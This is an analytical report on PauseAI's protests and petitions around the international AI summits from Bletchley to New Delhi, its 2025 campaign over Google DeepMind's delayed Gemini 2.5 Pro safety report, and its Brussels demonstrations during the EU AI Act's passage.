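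A longer-term influence is harder to rule out. Companies may accept voluntary promises because they sense public unease and want to head off stricter rules, and protests since May 2023 were one sign of that unease. Other signs, which all reached far more people, were the open letter of March 2023, the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and opinion polls. If the protests did contribute, the result would be awkward for PauseAI, because a voluntary promise can give governments a reason to postpone the binding rules it wants.

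DailyAI doubted more broadly that protest would work against AI. It credited protest with results against genetically modified food, nuclear weapons and climate change, but argued that world leaders accepted those dangers more widely. The Bletchley signatories had already acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, so ignorance of the danger was no longer the main obstacle. They had not concluded that AI development should stop, and twenty people chanting outside a ministry gave them little new reason to change their view.

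### London, 21 November 2024

The network of safety institutes agreed on in Seoul first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the American government as host. Britain held its own conference there on 21 and 22 November, where companies that had signed the Seoul commitments could discuss with researchers how to write their safety frameworks. Greenberg (2024), in *UK to Host New AI Safety Conference in San Francisco*, quoted Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, as saying that the conference would help to "design practical and effective approaches to AI safety".

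PauseAI's supporters had welcomed these meetings because France seemed to be dropping safety from its summit. A post on the group's chat server, *2024 November SF AI Safety Summit* (2024), proposed getting China invited, writing to the ministers who would attend, and protesting in San Francisco. According to the post, the organisers had left China out of Seoul as well, but according to CSIS, China was invited to the ministers' meeting there. China was not a member of the new network, which consisted of nine countries and the European Union.

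PauseAI called a protest in London for 4:30 pm on 21 November, under the slogan "Come back from San Francisco with a treaty". It was then 8:30 am in San Francisco, where a network of AI safety institutes was starting the second day of its meeting. The institutes test models and share research but have no authority to negotiate a treaty, and China, whose agreement a treaty would need, was not there. The network adopted a joint mission statement, and its members and several foundations committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content.

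The London protest was part of another international day of action, and some of the events were tiny. In PauseAI's announcement (2024), the organiser at the University of Victoria in Canada promised to be there between classes and said that anyone who found nobody there should hold a sign and talk to people themselves. A count of cities would give the Victoria event the same weight as London's.

The exact turnout in London is unknown, but it was below 50, since Miller says that no protest by the British chapter had drawn that many people by the spring of 2025. The announcement scheduled one hour for the protest, after which everyone would move to a pub near Parliament. PauseAI later left the day out of its list of milestones, which skips from the May protests to those before the Paris summit in February 2025.

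## Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026

For the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, PauseAI announced protests in 18 cities, more than for any earlier summit. A year later, for the summit in New Delhi, it asked supporters to sign a petition and email their policymakers instead. Over the same period, the host governments gave safety less and less space on the agenda. These two campaigns therefore test whether protesters can keep safety on the agenda after the host has lost interest in it, which the earlier campaigns could not test.

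### Eighteen cities announced

PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed dates from 7 to 11 February and cities in sixteen countries, including New York, Berlin, Melbourne, Kinshasa, Brazzaville, N'Djaména and three cities in Norway. The organisers had yet to settle the details for Zürich and Milan.

Only the London protest has an independent turnout figure. In *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, an article in Westminster Extra, Jones reports that about 20 people met in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February, the day before the summit opened. A London protest before the Seoul summit had drawn about the same number. Baird and Miller's event page, *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, lists seven sign-ups, so online registrations are a poor guide to turnout.

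The evidence about the Melbourne protest comes from its organisers, PauseAI's Australian branch. The branch's log of its work records the protest and coverage in the newspapers owned by Nine, which publishes The Age and The Sydney Morning Herald, but gives no turnout. In a later petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (PauseAI Australia, 2026), the branch credited the protest with starting its campaign and inspiring a volunteer to found a chapter in Canberra.

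Announcements are almost the only evidence for protests in the other 16 cities. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* advertised protests on three consecutive days at the Puck Building in Manhattan. *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* announced an information session and a group photograph, followed by a vigil at twilight. These events may well have gone ahead. PauseAI later described the Paris protest as larger than the one before Seoul and said that it had expanded to Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The 18 cities included Kinshasa but no Kenyan city, so either Kenyan volunteers organised something late or the summary is mistaken. "Larger" probably refers to the number of places, since PauseAI gave no headcount.

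The most important gap concerns Paris itself, the one city where delegates and reporters could have seen a street protest. The city was on PauseAI's list, and *Pause AI Pre-Summit Conference* describes plans by the French branch, Pause IA, for a day of talks there on 8 or 9 February. The branch had not yet booked an auditorium. It is unknown whether the conference took place or how many people joined a street protest in the city.

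Other groups protested in Paris for different reasons. On 7 February, students from an anti-industrial assembly blocked a university building to cancel classes that, in their view, celebrated technological development, according to a press release (AGAIP, 2025). The same day, a coalition of French civil society organisations launched a manifesto, *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (Hiatus, 2025). It opposes the technology industry's hold on public policy and AI's harm to people and the environment. Reporters could therefore cover criticism of the summit without mentioning extinction.

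Although the protests took place in more cities, the known coverage is thinner than for the two earlier summits, both of which led to an article in TIME that quoted protesters. Jones reported the demand fully, but for a local London paper on 14 February, three days after the summit closed. One likely reason is that the Paris summit produced much more news of its own. Another is that the Paris protest, which reporters could have reached most easily, seems to have been a minor part of the effort.

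### A smaller request

PauseAI asked for less in Paris than it had before. It had called for an immediate pause at Bletchley and for treaty negotiations before Seoul, but now it mainly asked the French organisers to make safety the focus of the meeting. The official programme's five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the first theme as building open public infrastructure for AI. No theme was devoted to safety, though trust in AI came closest.

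PauseAI's petition to President Emmanuel Macron, *Make AI Safety the Focus at the Paris AI Action Summit!*, went online on 17 January. The group asked for at least one session on treaties to reduce catastrophic risks and at least one on international bodies to enforce them. It also wanted delegates to be able to compare what each country was doing. The petition gathered 1,141 signatures. On 4 February, *Thanks for supporting our petition* (Vinje, 2025) directed signatories to the nearest protest.

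France could have scheduled a session on treaties with little effort and without committing itself or anyone else to a pause, so the failure of this request is stronger evidence of the host's priorities than the failure of the larger demands at Bletchley. However, the petition opened only 24 days before the summit, when the organisers had probably fixed most of the programme.

Local organisers made the case differently. Baird and Miller wrote that the French government had "caved to lobbying pressure" and was refusing to discuss the threat of extinction, and they asked the British government to be braver. The New York organisers began their announcement with present harms such as deepfakes, discrimination and autonomous weapons. They asked the "few influential individuals" in Paris to vote for international enforcement of AI safety, although governments do not vote at these summits. In Parliament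 Square, protesters still demanded an "AI Pause Treaty".

The London protesters were also able to see the declaration before governments signed it, which campaigners rarely can, because a draft had leaked the week before. Jones wrote that it showed very little progress on safety regulation. The draft supported a complaint that had until then rested mostly on the summit's name and programme. But PauseAI had called the protests by mid-January, without knowing that a draft would appear, and it did not revise its demands to address the wording. A journalist could have put a request for a specific paragraph to a minister more easily than a request for a treaty, though with one day left it would still have had little chance of success.

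### What the Paris declaration contained

Sixty countries signed the Paris summit declaration, according to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). The declaration endorsed AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". It also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. It set no new limits, thresholds or tests for frontier models.

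Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for controls on AI, said that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". He called the omission of safety a recipe for disaster. The drafters did mention safety, but treated it as something earlier meetings had dealt with. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, described the change as a move from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", by which the hosts meant the adoption of AI.

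The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President J. D. Vance came closest to explaining the American decision in his speech to the summit, where he said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reports that a British spokesperson cited concerns about national security and "global governance", and that Alex Norris, a minister, denied that Britain was siding with the Americans.

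The evidence that protesters influenced Britain's refusal to sign the Paris text is weak. The refusal came two days after protesters in Parliament Square had asked their government to do better than the French on safety, and Britain complained partly that the text did not deal properly with national security. But the protesters had asked Britain to lead negotiations towards a treaty, and nobody reported them asking it to withhold a signature. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, did not go to Paris, and eWeek noted that his government's plan for AI put innovation first and scarcely mentioned safety. The government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same month, which makes it unlikely that it was moving towards PauseAI's position.

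### New Delhi by petition and email

India opened the fourth summit on 16 February 2026, and heads of government met on the 19th and 20th. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* offered supporters two actions that would each take about a minute. They could sign a petition or use an online tool that drafted a personal email to the officials and politicians who shape their country's position on AI.

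The tool covered thirteen countries, namely Britain, France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Romania, Serbia, Czechia, Slovakia, Australia, Canada and Nigeria, and a German version was under construction. It did not cover India, the host, or the United States and China, whose agreement a pause would need most. The split between PauseAI and PauseAI US may explain the American gap. Volunteers had formed an Indian chapter only in the autumn of 2025. The campaign could therefore press visiting governments to speak up in New Delhi, but it organised no emails from Indian citizens to the people who wrote the agenda.

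The demands had softened again. PauseAI Global's *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026) called on delegations to argue publicly for binding safety standards and for "red lines" prohibiting AI systems that improve themselves without control, systematically deceive people, or help someone develop a biological weapon. An international body would check compliance, governments would register large training runs, and countries that crossed the lines would face joint sanctions. The petition raised the question of when development must be halted but did not demand a pause. PauseAI could point to allies for this weaker position. More than 100 British parliamentarians supported binding rules for the most powerful systems, and twelve Nobel laureates had called for an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

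National groups adapted the petition. *The UK Must Lead on AI Safety at Global Summits* (PauseAI Global, 2026) addressed the British government and cited polling in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. PauseAI's Montreal community named Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, as the decision-maker on its version.

The New Delhi petition had between 1,000 and about 3,900 signatures when the leaders met, probably more than the Paris petition received and possibly three times as many. PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting!* (2026) announced on 12 February, a week before the meeting, that the petition had reached 1,000 signatures across several countries. The Canadian page showed 3,887 in March, and the international page showed 3,889. The British page and an earlier version of the Australian page both showed exactly 4,977. The Australian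 page later reached 6,796, although the Australian branch reported only 70 signatures from its own campaign. The pages evidently shared one counter, so adding their totals would count the same people several times.

Even the highest of these figures was small compared with the support for other appeals. By November 2025, more than 108,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. During the summit, the Indian government collected 250,946 pledges to use AI responsibly in 24 hours, against a target of 5,000, as the Press Information Bureau's *Guinness Record Marks India’s AI Resolve* (2026) reported. The chip maker Intel sponsored that campaign. Because the pledge covered only the signers' own conduct and required nothing of the government or Intel, both could easily promote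 it.

PauseAI promised to publish how many people had taken part, in how many countries, and how many policymakers they had contacted, but it seems not to have done so. The only published figures for emails come from Australia, where supporters sent 70, including some to the responsible minister, Tim Ayres, and to an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. The Australian log records no replies. In the same month, a volunteer at a book event asked another assistant minister, Andrew Leigh, whether researchers' warnings of existential risk meant that AI development should have red lines, and he said yes. His answer did not commit the government, but it is the clearest response from a politician in that month's log.

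The Australians also put up posters in Canberra, made two videos and sent a press release to technology journalists. PauseAI's *India Impact Summit* advertised a workshop there, which showed a single sign-up. The most visible product of the international campaign was probably an article in the French weekly Nouvel Obs, signed by 40 experts, four of them Australian. It reached readers in France, which had hosted the previous summit, and an editor had more reason to publish experts than an unknown volunteer.

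### Why there was no march in New Delhi

PauseAI's campaign page listed no street protest in New Delhi or anywhere else, and the Australian log mentions none for the summit. The Brussels demonstration and the large London march both took place after the leaders had left, and the London marchers addressed chief executives, according to PauseAI (2026). Supporters were evidently still willing to protest in the street that month.

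PauseAI did not publicly explain why it changed its method for New Delhi, but it did explain why it wanted emails. If hundreds of people in a dozen countries contacted their representatives, it argued, politicians would see an organised group of voters who would be watching the result. The group makes the same argument for protests. Emails suit the argument better in one respect, because an official can tell that the sender lives in her country and can read what the sender wants. But emails are easier to ignore, and they do not attract photographers.

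Practical reasons probably counted for as much. PauseAI had planned a conference and a large demonstration in Brussels for December 2025. In November it moved the event to 21–23 February because several speakers and participants could not come so close to Christmas, and because the new dates allowed Stuart Russell to attend. The newsletter announcing the change did not mention New Delhi. In the same newsletter, PauseAI said that its organising director, its first full-time employee, would leave at the end of the year. A march in New Delhi would have been difficult even if everyone had wanted one, because PauseAI entered 2026 with a vacancy in the job that mattered most for protests, a major event fixed for the weekend after the summit, and an Indian chapter a few months old.

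The change of method did not solve the timing problem. Emails can reach officials who are still preparing their government's position, but the petitions went online between 31 January and 4 February, about two weeks before the summit opened. The Paris petition had been late even though it started earlier relative to its summit.

### Did protest fail, or did the hosts change course?

The New Delhi summit continued a shift from governance to commerce. That shift had started in Paris, according to a Fortune report cited in *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, a critique by the Indian outlet BOOM. India's stated aim was "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* reported 600,000 attendees and 92 signatories to the declaration, and described an official programme focused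 on infrastructure, computing power and fair access to AI.

The protests failed if their purpose was to keep safety at the centre of the summits. PauseAI called protests before or during three summits and ran a petition for the fourth, but each successive host gave safety less attention. Turnout in London was no higher for the Paris summit than for the Seoul summit. PauseAI reduced its demands from a pause to a session on the summit programme and still got nothing that can be traced to its efforts.

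Protests do not appear to have helped keep safety on the summit agenda in the first place. Rishi Sunak's government chose safety as the theme for Bletchley and set the objectives weeks before the October protests. Campaigners therefore had no earlier success to defend when governments with other interests took over.

France wanted investment and a position between the United States and China, as RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* pointed out, and it modelled the Paris summit on the large annual climate conferences. India, its co-host there, wanted AI for development. The United States had a new administration from January 2025, and Starmer's government wanted growth. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes every summit as a struggle between the aims of the host country and those of the industry, with the original idea of a safety summit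 weakening over time. This gives some support to the London protesters' charge of lobbying, though a government that wants data centres and has a national AI company to promote needs little persuading.

Hosts also like a long list of signatories, which discourages demanding texts. *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), published in Organiser, a magazine sympathetic to the Indian government, presented the move from "risk" to "impact" as an achievement. It compared 91 signatures in New Delhi with 29 at Bletchley, 11 in Seoul and 60 in Paris. The Seoul figure is misleadingly low because it omits countries that signed only the ministers' statement, but the upward trend is real. A host that counts signatures has a reason to leave out anything as contentious as a binding limit, regardless of how many people protest outside.

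Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Nobel laureates and the British parliamentarians all had easier access to ministers and newspapers than PauseAI did, but they did not restore safety to the agenda either. Concerns other than extinction also lost out. After New Delhi, Amnesty International complained in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* that the summits had repeatedly failed to produce binding protections for human rights and had lacked strong participation by civil society from the start. When campaigners with different aims and very different resources all fail at the same meeting, the size of one group's protest is unlikely to be the reason.

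The hosts' own priorities therefore explain the decline better. The two summits suggest that a few dozen protesters and a few thousand signatures were the wrong way to change a host's mind about its summit's purpose. They do not show that protest is useless, because nobody tried a large one. PauseAI could fairly answer that politicians followed their economic interests because too few voters had objected, and nothing that happened in Paris or New Delhi could refute that.

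France has since moved partway back towards safety. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms. The appeal's title includes the word "safety", which Macron's government had removed from the title of its summit. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that the text lacked teeth. Stanciuc's report appeared on 10 November, four days before campaigners marched in Paris, so the march itself cannot have prompted the companies to sign. However, the organisers had already announced it, and campaigners' longer-running pressure may have played some part.

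### The next summit

Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. It had not set a date when IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reported this after the New Delhi summit, but people in the field expected July instead of February. Ireland and Saudi Arabia also announced AI summits for later in 2026, which IAPP expected to be more regional.

PauseAI does not appear to have announced a protest for the Swiss summit. It lists national chapters in France and Germany but not Switzerland, and Zürich was one of the two cities for which it had no details in February 2025. The French and German chapters could send people across the border, and a summer date would make that easier. If the group wants to affect the programme this time, it will need to act months before the summit opens, while Swiss officials are still choosing the themes.

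French campaigners organised a march around a meeting they considered more important, the one between Trump and Xi. On 14 November 2026, Pause IA and Stop The AI Race called people to march from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one and on to the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant published the organisers' call under the title *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*. Eight days before the march, a French technology site covered the plan under the headline *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026). Although Paris was not hosting the meeting and neither president would be there, the march drew, by the organisers' count, about five times as many people as had stood in Parliament Square on the eve of the Paris summit.

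## The campaign over Google DeepMind's Seoul promises, 2025

In 2025 PauseAI's British chapter accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at the Seoul summit a year earlier. Supporters protested outside the company's London headquarters on 30 June, and the chapter published a letter from 63 British politicians on 29 August. Neither the protest nor the letter was timed to a summit or vote, but campaigners could now cite the text of the Seoul commitments against Google.

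### A model without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". Google published no model card, the document where AI companies usually explain how they tested a model and what they found. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told the news site TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". She said Google would first collect feedback from a limited release, then publish the card when it launched the finished product. But TIME reported that Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

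Journalists raised the issue before any protester did. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune on 9 April, described an apparent breach of the promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023, a G7 code of conduct from that October, and the Seoul commitments. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when asked whether AISI or its American counterpart had also tested the model, although it had given AISI earlier versions of Gemini.

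Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI's account of these weeks mentions the unnamed testers but omits the detailed results, which makes Google's reporting look less detailed than it was by the end of April.

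### Which promise Google was said to have broken

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* relies on two of the Seoul commitments. The first commits companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI accused Google of violating only the spirit of this commitment. The second, commitment VIII, requires companies to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks. PauseAI said Google had "explicitly" violated it by not disclosing whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. The politicians' letter also cited commitment VIII.

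The accusation under paragraph VIII is the stronger of the two. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve no government, but the company then has to say so, and in April Google would not say whether it had involved one. In Google's defence, the paragraph sets no deadline. The exception for sensitive information also covers details that would increase risk, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* pointed out. But it is hard to see how this exception could cover AISI's involvement, since Google disclosed that involvement to a reporter in August.

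Google never published a detailed interpretation of the text. Its spokesperson said in August that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Doshi's earlier explanation implies a narrow reading of "deploying", under which an experimental release does not count and does not yet require a safety report. The campaigners replied that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. They had the better argument on this point, given how many people already had access.

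### The protest at the London office

PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) demanded that Google define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which governments and outside organisations had tested it and when. PauseAI described a moratorium as its ultimate goal, but at this protest it asked only that Google keep its existing promises.

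PauseAI had expected more than 100 people, but *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* (Shu, 2025) reports that about 60 came. That was still three times the turnout in Parliament Square on the eve of the Paris summit, and more than at any earlier protest by the British chapter. But the chapter had also held PauseAI's first conference in London that month, for around 60 volunteers from several countries. Many of the protesters may have been in town for the conference, in which case the turnout is little help in judging whether protests at a company's office attract more people than protests timed to a summit.

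The protesters staged a mock trial of Google. Business Insider covered it under the headline *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety*. The article reported their demand for clarity about safety testing and included a quotation comparing the regulation of AI companies unfavourably with that of sandwich shops. It appears to be the only substantial press coverage of the day. The protest, held with no summit nearby, therefore got about as much coverage as the London protest before the Seoul summit, and more than the protest before the Paris summit.

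The modest demand obscured PauseAI's main aim, a moratorium, even for someone who followed such protests closely. The group's placards and speeches at the event were about Google's Seoul promises, and Shu, who compiles news of protests against AI, told her readers that PauseAI's name might mislead them because the group was not specifically in favour of a moratorium.

On 24 June, six days before the protest, a parliamentarian asked whether the technology secretary would discuss the Seoul commitments with Google, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). A second question, which mentioned Gemini 2.5 Pro, came two days after the protest, according to another Parallel Parliament page with the same title. The protest might have prompted the second question but not the first, though PauseAI's preparations could have contributed to both. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave the same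 answer each time. She did not say whether Google had broken its promise, but said that she expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was in ongoing discussions with Google DeepMind and other developers.

### The politicians' letter and Google's admission

PauseAI's volunteers spent part of the summer emailing their members of Parliament. This led to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which was addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive and made the same three demands as the protest. The press reported 60 signatories, but the published list has 63 names. Fourteen were members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats. Twenty were peers, two were bishops, and 27 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The best known included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights.

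The letter called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust" and warned of extinction but did not ask for a pause, so politicians from more than ten parties could sign it without endorsing PauseAI's programme. Miller told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations, and that it had picked Google because DeepMind was close by. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4.

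PauseAI gave TIME the letter before publication. While TIME was preparing its article, Google told the magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI, but only after releasing the model to the public. Fortune had tried and failed to get this answer in April. Google also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Its reply to TIME gave most of the explanation that paragraph VIII required, five months late.

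This disclosure is the campaign's best-supported effect on the company. Google had refused to answer the same question when only reporters were asking, but it answered when a reporter called about a letter from 60 politicians. The delay may also have helped, because by August the model was old news and the admission was less damaging. Still, a documented exchange connects the question, the answer and the letter. No such exchange is documented for any of the summit protests.

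The letter also drew wider coverage than the protest. Besides the TIME exclusive, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) in Fortune set out all three demands. Both articles dated the Seoul summit to February 2024 instead of May, but this did not weaken the accusation, which depended on what Google had signed rather than the date.

### Westminster Hall, 10 December

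PauseAI UK then proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety and helped organise it. In Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber, Members of Parliament can question a minister on a topic but cannot vote on it. According to Miller, the chapter sent a memo to every member beforehand and drafted some of the speeches.

The debate transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2025) confirms that the group was closely involved. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent who had signed the August letter, opened the debate by thanking Miller and a colleague for their help and urging members to read PauseAI's briefing. He complained that a sandwich had more regulation than AI companies, a comparison the protesters had made in June. He may have got it from the briefing or a draft speech, so it does not show that he had noticed the protest.

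Miller writes that several of the letter's signatories spoke, but the transcript shows two, Mohamed and Ben Lake. Lake came closest to PauseAI's position. He wanted a global prohibition on superintelligence until people could understand and control it, and he asked the government to convene another safety summit because the later summits had put growth first. Most other speakers talked about chatbots, deepfakes, copyright or bias.

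Nobody mentioned the Seoul commitments or the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mohamed said AISI depended on companies' good will, and Anneliese Dodds, a former minister, doubted the government's assurance that companies were conforming with international agreements. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not respond to this. He declined to promise an AI bill. He said AISI had tested more than 30 models and that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use.

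If PauseAI's staff wrote parts of Mohamed's speech, they influenced what a member said in Parliament. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that any street protest had an effect. But Mohamed already agreed with PauseAI and had no power over legislation, and the minister kept to the government's existing policy.

### Early access to Gemini 3

The strongest claim that the campaign changed Google's behaviour, rather than its public statements, is based on the launch of its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, less than three months after the letter. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote that the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". Miller calls the sequence notable but does not say that the letter caused Google to provide this access.

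Google DeepMind's practices and reporting improved soon after PauseAI's accusation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), dated the month of the launch, gives outside testers' findings on weapons, hacking, manipulation and sabotage. One test used about 75,000 prompts. But the letter had asked for a definition, a timetable, and the names and dates of outside tests, not for AISI to get early access. Google named AISI and three companies in its announcement but gave no testing dates, and the report itself refers to "third party evaluator(s)".

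Early access may have been Google's normal practice. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. If AISI received the earlier versions of Gemini before release, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, perhaps because Google rushed it out as an experiment. In that case, the company would have resumed giving early access even without a letter.

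Officials could also have asked for access themselves. Clark's answers show that AISI was already talking to the company in the summer, and the two sides had wider business together. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published the day after the Westminster Hall debate, the company promised AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum also covers possible versions of Gemini for government departments and English schools. It is not legally binding and came three weeks after the Gemini 3 launch, but the negotiations probably started earlier, and a company in such talks had good reason to keep AISI satisfied.

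Bad press is another possible cause. Fortune had embarrassed Google in April without help from protesters, and TIME did so again in August, prompted by the letter.

A dated list of the Gemini models that AISI received would settle much of this. If AISI had early access to the models before 2.5 Pro, and to any that Google released between April and August, the letter was unnecessary. If early access began or resumed only with Gemini 3, the letter and the TIME article are much more plausible causes. Records of when Google decided to grant access would also help. The letter and the article appeared on the same day, so someone inside the company would have to explain what had worried its managers to separate the effects of the two.

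A comparison with other companies would also help, because if firms that PauseAI had not targeted improved at the same time, that would suggest a common cause such as pressure from officials. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether AISI had received equivalent access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on its access to models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On the public evidence, the letter may have made early access somewhat more likely, but a return to normal practice explains that access at least as well.

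### What the protest and the summit each added

The street protest seems to have contributed least to the outcome. Journalists raised the complaint, and the accusation under paragraph VIII depended on Google not answering Fortune's questions. The protest turned the complaint into three demands and gave volunteers something to do together, which may have made the later email campaign easier. The letter added signatories Google could not easily ignore, and TIME got Google to make the admission. PauseAI could have written the same letter without a protest, though perhaps with fewer volunteers to send the emails.

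The Seoul promises gave outsiders a standard they could apply thirteen months later. The White House promises covered safety reports for major new models more directly, but paragraph VIII of the Seoul text dealt specifically with the role of governments, and Britain had co-hosted the summit. British politicians therefore had a good reason to ask whether Google had kept its word.

PauseAI said it wanted to protect the legitimacy of the AI summits and make future regulation easier. Those aims are in tension, because each broken promise that campaigners expose is also a reason to stop relying on promises. Miller drew that conclusion when he told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for real regulation. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said before the 2024 election that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the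 government had reportedly delayed its plans for a law. Without a law, no regulator or court could decide whether Google had broken paragraph VIII.

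## Brussels and the European Union's AI law

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a binding AI law. Protesters could have chosen from several public dates as the law was made and later amended, but PauseAI does not appear to have used any of them. The group has demonstrated twice in Brussels, and neither date depended on a vote. In May 2023, five people stood outside a Microsoft office during a company event. In February 2026, about 100 people gathered outside the European Parliament at the end of a training weekend that the organisers had scheduled around their speakers.

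The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. It does not limit how capable a model may become, so even strict enforcement would be far less restrictive than a pause in development.

| Date | The AI Act | AI safety protest in Brussels |
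|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Parliament is preparing its position | Five people outside Microsoft |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | No report of one |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and member governments agree on the main terms | No report of one |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text | No report of one |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes an amendment | No report of one |
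| 23 February 2026 | The amendment is still pending | About 100 people outside Parliament |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect | No report of one |

### Outside Microsoft, 23 May 2023

In its call for the first protest, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, "and the EU, specifically", to organise a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were prepared. It chose Microsoft as the target because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and it thought Microsoft was well placed to support a pause.

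Volpicelli (2023), who covered the protest for Politico in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, counted five people objecting to an AI event hosted by Microsoft. One worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation, and another was a robotics student. Volpicelli called the demonstration "puny" but devoted most of the article to it. The protesters were a useful contrast for a reporter covering the companies' lobbying, as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was in Brussels that week to meet legislators and Sam Altman of OpenAI was touring European capitals.

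According to Volpicelli, the group wanted a halt to ever more powerful systems and a treaty that all governments would sign. He mentioned a summit only as something that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had already requested. That April, Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Lawmakers Call for Summit to Control ‘Very Powerful’ AI* reported that twelve MEPs working on the law had asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene one. The protesters were therefore repeating a request made five weeks earlier. Britain, which is outside the EU, hosted the first summit.

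Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, had also arranged to meet a Commission official on the day of the protest, but the meeting did not take place as planned. On 13 June, Euronews' *L'intelligence artificielle risque-t-elle de nous mener vers l'extinction ?* (2023) quoted him at length on the need for a summit and a moratorium. PauseAI counts the article as coverage of the protest, though its text mentions neither the protest nor Parliament's vote the next day.

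### The votes of 2023 and 2024

Around the time of the European Parliament's June vote, PauseAI supporters protested elsewhere, in London's Parliament Square on 8 June and in Melbourne, where Altman was speaking, on 16 June. PauseAI's early protest list has no event anywhere between the Bletchley summit and February 2024, and its later index includes only the two Brussels demonstrations. Another group could have held a small protest that neither list records.

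The best opportunity for a protest was probably from 6 to 8 December 2023, when negotiators for Parliament and the member governments met in Brussels with the rules for the most capable models still in dispute. The dates were public, and reporters were following the talks. PauseAI may have lacked people to send, since it had no Belgian chapter until 2026. It also wanted a global pause, which was not among the options under negotiation.

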